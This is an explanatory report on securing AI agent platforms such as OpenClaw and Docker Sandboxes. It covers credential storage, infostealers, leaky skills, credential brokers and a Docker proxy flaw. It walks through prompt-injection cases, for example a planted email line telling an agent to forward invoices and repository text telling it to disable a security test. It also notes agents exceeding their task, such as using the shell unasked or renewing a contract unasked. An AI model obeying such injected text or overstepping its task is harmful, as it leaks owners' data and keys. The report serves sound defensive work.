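# Security hardening of AI agent platforms: credential storage, plugin permissions, sandboxing and recovery

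## What an agent platform is and what it must protect

An AI agent platform is software that connects a large language model to tools, online accounts and a computer, and carries out commands in the model's output, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file. A chatbot, by contrast, only returns text for a person to read. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This definition covers coding agents such as Claude Code, agents that companies host for their staff, and general assistants that people install on their own machines.

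OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install themselves. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025. It spread as Clawdbot, was renamed Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and became OpenClaw at the end of that month. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that it gained more than 200,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub within weeks of the last renaming. By May 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues, it had passed 360,000 and was the site's sixth most-starred project. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention more than use. That attention drew security researchers before the project had a mature process for handling their reports, and they have since filed several hundred advisories (published notices of a flaw).

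### One request, step by step

Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw into seven components: messaging channels, a gateway, plugins and skills, the agent runtime, memory, the model provider, and local execution. The owner of an installation might, for example, message the agent on Telegram and ask it to summarise their mail and file the invoices.

A channel adapter, the code that links OpenClaw to Telegram, receives the message. It checks the sender against an allowlist (a list of what is permitted, with everything else refused), works out which conversation the message belongs to, and passes it to the gateway, the central server. The gateway authenticates whatever connects to it, queues messages so that only one runs at a time in each conversation, holds commands awaiting approval, and routes requests between the other components.

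Next the agent runtime, the program around the model, assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, relevant memory, the earlier conversation, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. A tool is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that searches mail or writes a file. A skill is a set of written instructions for the model, often with scripts attached. For example, an invoice skill might explain how to recognise an invoice and what to name the file. Pirch and colleagues warn against treating a skill as a fixed workflow. The model selects the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different contexts. Tools may also come from an MCP server, a program that offers them through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. "Plugin" means any third-party extension, including skills and MCP servers, although OpenClaw's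 documentation often uses the word only for code packages that run inside the gateway's process.

The runtime sends the prompt to the model, which may run at a company such as Anthropic or on the user's own hardware. The model's reply can contain a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, in this case to fetch this week's messages. To do that, the mail tool needs a credential (a password, API key or token that proves the right to use a service). The runtime handles simple tools, such as file reads, itself. It forwards shell commands through the gateway to a local execution process on the user's machine, which checks each command against an allowlist, checks whether it has approval, and executes it. If the operator has switched on the sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, the command runs inside a Docker container. Otherwise it runs directly on the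 host, with full access to files and processes.

The runtime appends the tool's output, such as the text of forty emails, to the same list of messages that holds the system prompt and the owner's request, then sends the whole list back to the model. The model outputs another call, to save an attachment, and the runtime appends that result too. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps. The gateway then delivers the summary to Telegram. The agent may also write to its memory, a set of text files that later sessions load. When the memory or conversation grows too long, the agent condenses it. Pirch and colleagues point out that a tool error or a planted sentence can remain in the condensed text and influence later behaviour.

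Attackers have reason to steal or corrupt much of what lies along this route, starting with the credentials for the mailbox and the model provider, and then the owner's files. They could also misuse the agent's power to act, since mail it sends goes out in the owner's name. Memory and configuration matter because a change to them outlasts the task. Transcripts, which OpenClaw keeps on disk, are easier to overlook. They contain tool arguments and results that the owner may never see in the chat.

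### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

One of the forty emails may contain a sentence telling the assistant to forward the other invoices to an outside address. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, a prompt injection has succeeded. This can happen because the loop gives the model the owner's request and the body of the email in one sequence of text, with only wording and labels to separate them. OpenClaw wraps outside content in markers for this reason. Its security guidance of May 2026 still described prompt injection as unsolved and called the warnings in a system prompt "soft guidance only". The guidance added that keeping strangers out of the chat does not remove the problem, because web pages, mail, attachments and pasted logs all carry text that other people wrote.

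In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools, planted instructions in the files of a code repository, and saw unsafe behaviour in nine of ten runs. Ten runs of an undefended agent on a superseded model are little evidence of the rate for a current one, and OpenClaw's maintainers report that stronger models resist better. The rate matters less for platform design than it seems, because someone who can send one email can send a thousand. Pirch and colleagues therefore treat the model as completely untrusted. In their view, an agent platform has to stay secure when its model is tricked, just as an operating system has to stay secure when a user falls for a phishing message.

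The harm an injection can do depends on the permissions and credentials the agent holds when it reads the injected text. This part of the problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the billing file. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for optional debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing information. Hardy explained that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and its own licence, and could not specify which to use for each file.

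The mail agent is a deputy of this kind. It sends mail with the owner's authority, but a stranger's email can determine what it sends. The mail service checks only the owner's token, which is valid. Goel describes a similar problem in companies, where an agent that works under company-wide credentials can fetch documents for an employee who has no right to open them. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but the engineers soon met programs that needed more than two. Agents are harder to fix because a model's tool call carries no reliable record of which sentence in the prompt led to it, whereas the compiler's code distinguished the file name the user had typed from the one built into the program.

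*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the kind of power the compiler had ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". A Unix program uses ambient authority when it opens a file. It presents no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. A shell command started by an agent likewise inherits access to the account's files, the network connection and any API keys in the environment variables, whether or not the task needs them. In Goel's experiment, the agent reached secrets in environment variables in all ten runs without defences.

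Both Hardy and Miller et al. favour capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and conveys the right to use it. The Tymshare user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file because the user had none. Capabilities limit the damage an agent can do but don't eliminate it. An agent that rightly holds one capability to read the mailbox and another to send mail can still combine the two if a planted sentence prompts it to.

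### Three design principles

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in shared computers, three of which apply directly to agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. An agent that files invoices needs to read mail and write to one folder, but it does not need shell access.

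Under complete mediation, the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. If a platform filters web requests from its browser tool but not from shell commands, an agent with both tools can bypass the filter by making its requests from the shell.

Fail-safe defaults require explicit permission for access, so anything nobody has considered stays forbidden. An agent platform should therefore refuse an unfamiliar tool until the operator allows it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions blocks legitimate work and somebody complains, whereas normal use never reveals a gap in a list of prohibitions. OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, describes such a gap in OpenClaw, which had relied on a list of forbidden changes to limit how an agent could alter the settings of its own gateway. In version 2026.4.23, the maintainers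 replaced that list with a short list of permitted changes and refused the rest.

All three principles assume an enforcer that the untrusted party cannot alter. In Pirch and colleagues' comparison with an operating system, the model corresponds to the user, tools to system calls, and the runtime to the kernel, which enforces its rules at a higher privilege level than the user's programs. They examined four agents, OpenClaw and three similar systems called IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four fed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context and enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. An attacker who subverts the part that processes input, such as email, therefore already has the same privilege level as the part that controls file access.

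### OpenClaw's trust model

A trust boundary is a line between two sides that a system trusts differently, so the system must check data or requests that cross it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* draws one such boundary around each gateway. The May 2026 guidance assumed one trusted operator inside it. By September, OpenClaw had widened this to a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Neither version guarantees protection between hostile users who share a gateway. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's powers, and session identifiers route messages without authorising users. By default, an unsandboxed agent with tools can read the conversations of every other agent on the gateway. People who distrust one another need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

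The model also defines what does not count as a flaw. The maintainers close reports of prompt injection that show no bypass of a policy, a login or a sandbox, and reports that assume hostile users on one gateway. They treat anyone who can change the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator. By default, commands run on the host without an approval prompt, which the maintainers describe as intentional. OpenClaw's security policy gives an installed plugin the same trust as local code, so malicious behaviour by a plugin is not in itself a vulnerability.

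These exclusions are defensible. No patch to OpenClaw's code can make a language model immune to manipulation, and a project with hundreds of incoming reports has to distinguish broken controls from controls it never offered. But the exclusions cover the harm users are most likely to encounter. The maintainers themselves write that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". A count of advisories therefore measures broken controls and is a poor guide to how often agents harm their owners.

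According to the advisory in OSV, the agent is not a trusted principal, which is why the maintainers restricted its changes to the configuration. Yet under the default settings the agent can run commands on the host without asking for approval, and an unsandboxed command can access the file system where that configuration is stored. The maintainers advise deciding first who may talk to the agent and then where it may act, assuming throughout that someone can manipulate the model. Under that assumption, security depends mostly on the limits on where the agent may act, but operators must set the strongest of these themselves because they are not on by default.

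### Attackers, and harm without one

Sending content for the agent to read requires the least of an attacker. According to OpenClaw's *Security* overview of October 2026, most chat channels answer a direct message from an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message, and an allowlist controls group access. A few workspace channels trust every member of the workspace. These controls do not cover emails or web pages, whose text reaches the agent through a tool it called.

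A plugin author starts with more access, because the runtime treats the text of an installed skill as a trusted source of instructions and plugin code runs within the gateway's process. Attackers have exploited this access, and there were hundreds of malicious skills by February 2026.

Malware on the host can read credentials, configuration and transcripts with the rights of the account it runs under, without having to deceive the model. OpenClaw's guidance treats disk access as the trust boundary and advises tight file permissions, but these do not stop a program running as the same user. Pirch and colleagues exclude attackers with direct access to the host from their analysis.

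A network attacker tries to reach the gateway from another machine. On a regular installation the gateway listens only on the loopback address, which other machines cannot reach, and it requires authentication. Container images are a documented exception and listen more widely by default. The gateway sits between all the other parts, and Suwansathit and colleagues note that whoever compromises it gains access to every component it mediates.

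An agent can cause harm without an attacker. Goel assumes agents that are "benign but fallible". In one of his tests, the task required only reading and writing files, and the agent had file tools, but it still used the shell in four of ten runs. This did no damage, but a mistake in a shell command can affect far more than a mistake with a file tool. In another example, a build tool fails and prints an API key into a log that the agent then reads. In a third, a sandboxed agent starts a deployment pipeline that runs outside the sandbox with production credentials, so the agent acts with more power than its own environment allows. Withholding the shell, the key or the permission to start the pipeline would prevent these cases, but screening incoming text for injections would not, because the text contains none.

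## Where agent platforms store credentials

An agent that files invoices overnight has to access the mailbox while its owner is asleep, so the platform needs the mailbox credential, or a way to fetch it, without anyone typing a password. This limits every storage method. Most methods protect a credential fairly well against a stolen laptop or another person's account, but much less well against other programs that run as the owner, including the agent's own shell commands.

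### Six ways to store a key

Many programs that use MCP servers keep keys in a plaintext configuration file. When the program opens, it reads the key from this file and passes it to the server. In *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, written for the identity company Okta, Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) found that any account on the machine could read the default configuration files of Claude Desktop and the code editors Cursor and VS Code. In some setups, the server could get its key only if the file held it in plaintext. Such files also end up in backups, and developers sometimes commit them to code repositories by mistake.

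An environment variable is a named value that a program passes on to the programs it starts. Storing a key in one keeps it out of the configuration file, but developers often set the variable in their shell's start-up file, which is also plaintext. The commands an agent runs can inherit keys for Anthropic, GitHub and Amazon Web Services (AWS) this way, according to Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*. Moving an MCP server into a container changes little, according to Winterford and colleagues, because anyone who can inspect the container's settings can see the variables in clear text.

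File permissions provide the next level of protection. On Unix systems, mode 600 lets only the owning account read or write a file, and mode 700 restricts a directory to its owner. These modes keep out other ordinary accounts, but not an administrator or a program running as the owner.

The operating system's keychain encrypts secrets and releases them once the user has logged in. macOS can ask the user before an unfamiliar program reads an item, while Windows and most Linux desktops generally release it to any program in the user's session. A keychain still protects secrets from malware that only copies files. Anthropic's desktop application uses the keychain for some of its data, including API keys entered in the configuration window and login tokens for centrally managed MCP servers. On Windows and Linux, the application stores the user's sign-ins to plugin servers unencrypted. It does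 not encrypt conversations on any system and relies on full-disk encryption instead.

Some platforms encrypt the credential file themselves. Netclaw's *Secrets Management* describes a platform that does this and keeps the decryption key in a separate directory, so a thief who copies only the credential file can't read the credentials. However, both directories are in the same home directory, so malware that copies all of it may get both the file and the key. Netclaw also blocks the agent from reading specific secret files and removes known secret patterns from output before the model receives it.

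An external secrets manager, such as HashiCorp Vault or AWS Secrets Manager, holds keys on a separate service and supplies them on request. The platform needs a credential to access the manager, and that credential has to be on the machine. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* warns that an agent with shell or AWS access can request a secret and receive it in plaintext. Amazon's remedy is a skill that tells the agent to use references, which other software replaces with the actual secrets at run time. The skill may prevent accidents, but the agent still has permission to request the secret. A credential broker adds the key to a request outside the agent's environment, so it works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

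The table compares the six options under these conditions: the agent is running, the disk has no full-disk encryption, the other account is not an administrator's, and the agent can run unsandboxed commands as its owner.

| Storage option | Stolen disk or backup | Another account on the machine | Malware running as the owner | Agent under prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext configuration file | Can read it | Can read it if permissions are loose | Can read it | Can read it |
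| Environment variable | Can read it if a start-up file sets it | Usually cannot | Can read it | Can read it, because commands inherit it |
| File restricted to the owner | Can read it | Cannot | Can read it | Can read it |
| Operating system's keychain | Cannot without the login password | Cannot | Often can while the keychain is unlocked | Often can, through a command |
| Encrypted file, key on the same machine | Can read it if the copy includes the key | Cannot if both are restricted | Can read it with the key | Can read it unless the platform blocks access |
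| External secrets manager | Gets at most the manager's access token | Cannot if the token is restricted | Can fetch it with the token | Can fetch it if its commands can use the token |

Encryption at rest does little in the last two columns. Full-disk encryption protects a laptop that is switched off, but once the owner has logged in, the operating system decrypts files for every program that has permission to open them. Malware running as the owner has the same permission as the agent platform. If the individual file is also encrypted, the platform has to decrypt it unattended, so its account can access everything needed to do so. Another program on that account can usually decrypt the file the same way, as malware already does with the encrypted password stores of web browsers.

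Encryption also doesn't separate one plugin from another. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* points out that a calendar skill and a skill that steals GitHub tokens had the same access to OpenClaw's keys, however the file was stored. Auth0 has an interest in this argument because it sells a service that issues a separate, limited token for each connection, but the argument is correct for skills whose scripts run as the owner.

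### OpenClaw's credential files and SecretRef

In January 2026, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, it kept most of its secrets in plaintext. *ClawdBot* (2026), by Hudson Rock, a company that tracks password-stealing malware, found authentication tokens, user profiles and the agent's memories in ordinary JSON and Markdown files, often readable by any process running as the user. The main configuration file held the gateway token, with which anyone who could reach the gateway could send it commands. Auth0 described another file, .env, that held the keys for connected services. Keys that users deleted from this file survived in backup copies and remained usable unless the user also revoked them at the service.

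OpenClaw responded with the SecretRef, a pointer that replaces a key in the configuration. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* (2026) documented it by 26 February, a month after Hudson Rock's warning. A SecretRef consists of the source type, the configured provider, and the name of the secret. The source can be an environment variable, a file, or a program that the gateway runs to obtain the value, such as the command-line tool for the password manager 1Password. The gateway looks up the values when it starts and keeps them in memory for later requests, so a brief failure of the password manager does not interrupt the agent.

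How well a SecretRef protects a key depends on where it points. A reference to 1Password takes the key out of OpenClaw's files, whereas a reference to another plaintext file only moves it. SecretRefs were also optional for each credential, and in May 2026 OpenClaw's *Secrets management* still told users that "Plaintext still works." SecretRefs don't cover credentials that change while the platform is running, because they are read-only and the platform has to write each new value somewhere. These credentials include the refresh tokens of OAuth, the protocol through which a user grants a program access to an account without giving it the password.

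A user who moves a key to a password manager may still have old copies in the .env file, in a copied configuration, or in a model catalogue that OpenClaw generated earlier. An audit command searches the known locations for plaintext, and a second command replaces supported keys with references and removes the old values. OpenClaw deliberately writes no backup of the removed values. Its maintainers advise operators to consider the migration complete only when the audit finds nothing and a sandbox or an external proxy protects any credentials that SecretRefs cannot cover.

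By September 2026 OpenClaw had also reduced the number of places where a key appears in the running program. OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* explains that, for model-provider keys behind SecretRefs, most of the code handles an encrypted placeholder. The gateway substitutes the real key just before sending the request, or slightly earlier if a provider's software library does not allow this. Logs and error messages therefore contain the placeholder. The real key is still in the gateway's memory, and the maintainers state that the scheme is not process isolation. Code plugins share that process, so the placeholder does not reliably hide the key from a malicious plugin.

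A newer shared store gives SecretRefs a fourth possible source. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, in its October 2026 edition, describes protected secrets, which the agent cannot read back, and agent-readable entries. The gateway passes agent-readable entries in plaintext to the commands it runs, and the agent can print them or send them elsewhere. An operator who chooses an agent-readable entry for convenience is in effect using an environment variable again. The store is a database file restricted to the owner, and OpenClaw warned in September that its values are "not encrypted at rest". OpenClaw's *Secrets* states that a SecretRef "does not stop a host-exec agent from reading files".

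A good deal therefore remains on disk. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises operators in its September 2026 edition to assume that anything in the platform's state directory may contain secrets:

- The main configuration file may still hold gateway tokens and provider settings.
- A credentials folder holds logins for channels such as WhatsApp.
- A shared database holds the OAuth access and refresh tokens for MCP servers.
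- Each agent has its own database, which contains its model-provider logins and its transcripts.
- Sandbox workspaces can accumulate copies of the files that the agent has read or written.

The transcripts can include tool results and passwords that the owner pasted into the chat. OpenClaw has moved transcripts from separate text files into the database, but its documentation still lists the old location as well, so an operator who wants to delete old conversations should check both. Redaction of logs and transcripts is always on, but it recognises only known secrets and typical key formats, so it may miss an ordinary password typed into the chat.

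### Malware that collects agent files

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, browser sessions and files likely to be valuable from a computer and sends them to its operator. Hudson Rock warned in a January article that infostealers would start targeting Clawdbot. The company named three common families, RedLine, Lumma and Vidar, and published a sample directory with a VPN password in the agent's memory. The sample was a reconstruction, and the company reported no victims in the article.

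In February 2026, Hudson Rock found an infected machine from which an infostealer had taken a user's OpenClaw files. They included the main configuration with its gateway token, the private key that identifies the user's device, and the files that hold the agent's personality and memories. An attacker with the token could connect to the agent from outside if the owner had exposed the gateway's port. Hudson Rock inferred from the agent's instructions that the memory files probably contained private messages and calendar entries. The company's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which has been active since 2018. It picked up the agent's files through a general routine that looks for certain file types and directory names, not through a component made for OpenClaw.

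A theft from one machine is little evidence of how common such thefts are. The attacker needed no knowledge of OpenClaw to steal from it, because its files were stored in plaintext in a predictable place. A keychain or an external manager would have protected the keys from this particular routine, but the memory files would still have been stolen.

Hudson Rock predicted that malware authors would soon write components for AI agents, and by autumn they had done so for the large commercial assistants. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reported Symantec's finding that new versions of the Aoki infostealer can steal API keys and tokens for coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini. A week later, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) covered Check Point's discovery of Aokigahara, which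 targets logins and sessions for Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, as well as cloud accounts. Given their similar names, the two may be related. Both reports describe what the malware is built to steal, which is weaker evidence than a count of victims.

Session theft is better established. Arntz (2026), in *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense*, reports Anthropic's warning that criminals were stealing the browser cookies that keep users logged in to Claude and using up the victims' paid allowance. A stolen cookie lets the thief skip the password and second login factor because the user has already supplied both.

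Keys for AI platforms are still a small share of the secrets that infostealers steal. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) summarises an analysis by the cloud security firm Wiz of secrets found on infected machines. AWS credentials made up 46 per cent of the secrets, Google Cloud credentials 13 per cent, GitHub tokens about 10 per cent, and AI platform keys, mostly OpenAI's, about 5 per cent. These shares do not measure how likely any one user is to lose a key. The cloud and GitHub figures matter as much to an agent's owner as the AI figure, because a coding agent can often reach those credentials too.

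### Keys that pass through the model

A key can also leak through the conversation without anyone opening the file that holds it, and secure storage does not protect it there. The key enters the conversation if the owner pastes it into the chat or a skill instructs the model to write it into a web request. A company that hosts the model then receives the key again at every step, and the platform saves it in the transcript. If the agent also writes the key to memory, an attacker can use prompt injection to retrieve it weeks later.

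OpenClaw's newer way of requesting a key keeps it out of the conversation. The agent names the credential it needs and gives a reason, the owner types the value into a masked field, and the gateway writes it directly to the credential store. The model receives only a reference to it. A skill not written to use this feature can still prompt the owner for the key in the chat.

*280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reports a scan of ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills, by the security company Snyk in early 2026. Snyk's automated analyser flagged 283 of 3,984 skills (7.1 per cent) as leaky, meaning that their instructions led the agent to mishandle secrets, for instance by passing API keys, passwords or card numbers through the model's context or into logs in plaintext. The 283 were working skills by careless authors, and Snyk treated them separately from the malware campaign on ClawHub that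 it had reported the day before.

One skill, moltyverse-email, which gives an agent its own email address, had the agent save the API key to memory and send the user an inbox link containing the key. Another, buy-anything, had the agent collect a card number and security code in the chat, put them into a command and, with the user's permission, save them to memory for the next purchase. A third exported session logs without removing secrets, so a key that another skill had mishandled could end up in a document meant for sharing.

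Snyk sells the analyser it used and published no error rate for it. The 7.1 per cent figure describes what the skills instruct agents to do, not how many users lost a key. It is also slightly uncertain which skills the figure covers. In its report on leaky skills, Snyk describes them as the entire ClawHub marketplace, but in a companion audit, Snyk (2026) attributes the same number of skills to ClawHub and a second registry, skills.sh.

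Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined both the text of skills and their behaviour when run. They randomly sampled a tenth of the skills on another marketplace, SkillsMP, and searched the code and instructions of these 17,022 skills to find 3,156 candidates for testing. They ran each candidate in a container with Claude Code and fake, individually marked credentials, three times on ordinary tasks and three times with a malicious instruction planted in content that the skill would read. Three reviewers then compared what each skill did with what it was supposed to do. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, 3.1 per cent of the sample, and judged 83 of these malicious and 437 careless.

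This is less than half of Snyk's rate, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Chen and colleagues required evidence beyond a suspicious instruction, counted malicious skills too, and studied a different and much larger marketplace. Their results are also inconsistent, since they state that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal execution but classify 237 as having behaved normally until a planted instruction triggered the leak. The total of 520 is more dependable than the claim about how easily the leaks occur.

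They traced 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills to output such as debugging messages. Programmers often print a token to the screen while testing a script. On their own machine only they see it, but an agent platform adds that output to the model's context. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the longer-lived refresh token. Both could reach the model provider without the skill's author or the model doing anything unusual.

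In 107 of the skills that leaked credentials through carelessness, developers had written the credentials directly into the published files. Some of these skills also leaked credentials through their output. Most of the developers removed the credentials after the researchers reported the problem, but they remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories. Deleting a published key does not disable it, so its owner has to revoke it.

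The closest count for MCP is older and covers only this kind of accidental publication. Winterford and colleagues cite an April 2025 study by GitGuardian, a company that searches code for secrets. The study examined repositories from an unofficial registry of MCP servers and found at least one secret in 202 of them, or 5.2 per cent. It did not cover the private configuration files on users' own machines, from which a locally run server often reads its key.

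## Letting an agent use a credential it cannot read

A credential broker adds keys to approved requests outside the agent's environment. Because the keys never enter that environment, a planted instruction cannot make the agent reveal them, and they cannot end up in a transcript. The broker is usually a proxy, a program that receives network requests and passes them on. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends this pattern, partly because the proxy can also refuse destinations that are not on an allowlist and log every request, and because the operator has to protect the keys in only one place.

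### One request through a broker

Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents inside virtual machines, includes a broker of this kind. Suppose an agent asks GitHub for the open issues in a repository. The agent's environment holds a placeholder such as "proxy-managed" instead of the GitHub token, and the request goes out with that placeholder. A proxy on the developer's machine, outside the virtual machine, intercepts the request. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy determines whether the request matches a service declared in the agent's configuration, which header (a labelled line at the top of a web request) should carry the credential, and what value to put there. The proxy then takes the real token from the operating system's keychain or a password manager, replaces the placeholder and forwards the request to GitHub. GitHub's response returns to the agent through the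 proxy.

A service's response can contain the key, for instance in an error message that repeats the request's headers. For keys that developers set up by hand, which Docker calls custom secrets, the proxy searches the response for the key in several common encodings and masks it. Docker warns that the filter will miss a key that a service has split up or transformed in an unusual way. The key can also be exposed if the proxy inserts it in the wrong part of a request. An earlier edition of Docker's *Manage credentials* described the proxy replacing a custom secret's placeholder anywhere in the request, including the body. A key in the body could end up in stored text that other people can read, such as a comment. The proxy now replaces the placeholder only in specified headers.

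Encryption makes a broker harder to build, because most services use HTTPS and an ordinary proxy can forward encrypted traffic but cannot read or change it. One solution is a custom tool, such as an MCP server, that has a program outside the sandbox make the authenticated request. Alternatively, the broker can decrypt the traffic, add the key and encrypt it again. This works with any web service, but the operator has to install and manage the broker's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the broker in place of the real destination. Some programs also ignore the setting that directs their traffic to a proxy, so their requests reach the service without a valid key and fail.

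Claude Code on the web, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in a cloud sandbox, uses a broker built specifically for Git, the program that records code changes and exchanges them with GitHub. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how this broker, a proxy, handles a push, which is an upload of the agent's changes. Git sends the push from the sandbox to the proxy, along with a limited credential that Anthropic created for this connection. The proxy verifies the credential and checks that the push is going to the right repository and only to the branch, or line of development, configured for the session. If everything matches, the proxy attaches the user's real GitHub token and sends the push on. Someone who stole the credential from the sandbox could not use it at GitHub, because only the proxy accepts it.

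### Misuse through permitted calls

The Git proxy prevents theft of the GitHub token, but it does not check the code being pushed. If a prompt injection leads the agent to write a back door and push it to the configured branch, the proxy attaches the real token as usual. Likewise, a mailbox broker that permits sending mail would send an invoice to a stranger at the agent's request. A broker misused in this way is another confused deputy. Anthropic warns that an agent behind a proxy can still send data to any domain on the allowlist, and advises particular care where the agent has broad permissions on one of those domains.

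The difference between holding a key and using it is clearest with SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and sign their changes. Docker Sandboxes can forward signing requests to a program on the host. Code in the sandbox can then get valid signatures, but it cannot read or copy the private key.

The more closely the broker examines each operation, the less an agent can misuse the credential. Docker has developers approve credentials by domain, so an agent can use a GitHub token approved for GitHub's domain to read an issue or to change any repository the token covers. Docker's separate network rules can also distinguish requests by web address, but someone has to write those rules. Anthropic's proxy can check the branch because Anthropic built it to interpret Git operations, whereas a general-purpose proxy isn't built to interpret requests to the hundreds of services an agent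 might call.

The agent must also be unable to alter the broker. Docker's proxy can obtain a key by running a command on the host. Docker tells developers to keep the program this command runs, and everything that program loads, outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could rewrite the program, and the host would run the altered version with the developer's permissions.

### Delegated access and the agent's own identity

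A broker hides a key without reducing what it permits, whereas delegated access reduces the permissions. Under OAuth, the user approves a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or sending mail, and the service issues an access token that works only for those. With only the scope for reading, the invoice agent could not forward invoices by email, even if it tried to follow a planted instruction. But scopes are often broader than the task. Permission to read mail usually covers the whole mailbox, even if the agent needs only this month's invoices.

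Access tokens commonly expire within minutes or hours. A program that runs longer uses a refresh token to get new ones, so the refresh token is more valuable and more important to keep outside the sandbox. Docker's proxy can handle the OAuth sign-in on the host and keep the tokens there. An agent's configuration can turn this protection off, and the real tokens then enter the sandbox.

Companies can narrow access further by issuing a token for each task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how this works. When an employee gives an agent a job, the company's systems create a task token that records who asked, which running agent is doing the work, and what the job permits. The agent's software then exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential valid for one resource and one kind of action. The company can therefore refuse a request before the agent reaches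 the resource. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The agent may read the code, run tests and open a draft of the change for review, but its credentials do not allow it to merge the change into the product. If the agent reads an instruction in the repository to disable a security test, it can propose that change but cannot merge it.

OpenAI also advises companies to give an agent an identity separate from the employee's. If the agent signs in as the employee, it receives all of the employee's permissions, the service's logs show the same name for both, and an administrator cannot cut off the agent without locking out the employee. If the agent instead has a single company-wide account, employees gain the agent's access, a problem Goel described. A request should therefore identify both the agent and the person it is working for, and the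 service should allow only what both of them may do. Standards for this are unfinished, and the agent authentication proposal that OpenAI cites was still an individual draft in August 2026.

Even a carefully limited token cannot block every action that falls outside the task. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's payment limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI's answer is to require separate approval for new commitments.

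### A stolen key compared with a stolen token

An invented example illustrates the value of narrow, short-lived access. A developer can write to 40 repositories, and a coding agent works on one of them overnight. At 02:00 a thief copies the agent's credential. The developer notices at 09:30 and immediately revokes everything.

If the agent held the developer's own long-lived key, the thief had write access to 40 repositories for seven and a half hours, or 300 repository-hours. The access could have lasted for months if nobody had noticed. If the agent instead held a 15-minute token for one repository, issued at 01:55, the token expired at 02:10 whether or not anyone noticed the theft. The thief then had ten minutes in one repository, or a sixth of a repository-hour, which is 1/1,800 of the access the key gave.

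That ratio overstates the benefit, because a script can copy the one repository or push a malicious change to it in seconds, well within the ten minutes, and expiry does not undo the damage. The thief could never reach the other 39 repositories, so in a quick attack the narrow scope protects more than the short lifetime does.

The token's short lifetime also helps less if the thief has left malware in the agent's environment, because the malware can copy each new token as it arrives. The thief then has access to the one repository until morning. This amounts to 7.5 repository-hours, still a fortieth of the exposure from the long-lived key. A thief who stole the refresh token could keep obtaining new access tokens without the malware. A broker would have kept both tokens out of the agent's environment, although the malware could still have sent requests through the broker while the sandbox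 was running.

### Docker Sandboxes: approvals that the proxy did not enforce

A broker concentrates risk because it holds real keys and attaches them to requests from software that nobody fully trusts. If the broker omits a check, the sandbox around the agent does not help. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, published an example in *CVE-2026-136998* on 30 November 2026.

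In Docker Sandboxes, an agent can come as a kit, a packaged configuration that developers download from a registry or a code repository. The kit names the domains that should receive each key. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September, Docker had asked developers to approve a third-party kit's request for credentials and saved the approved domains in a file. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) reports Kennedy's finding that the proxy never used the saved domains. It checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, then sent the key to whatever domains the current version of the kit named.

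An attacker could therefore publish an honest kit, wait for approval, and change the destination in an update. Kennedy tested this with a dummy key and a server on his own machine. He approved a kit for Anthropic's domain, then replaced it with a version that named his server. The proxy sent the key there without a new approval prompt. The approval persisted after he deleted the sandbox. The log recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it.

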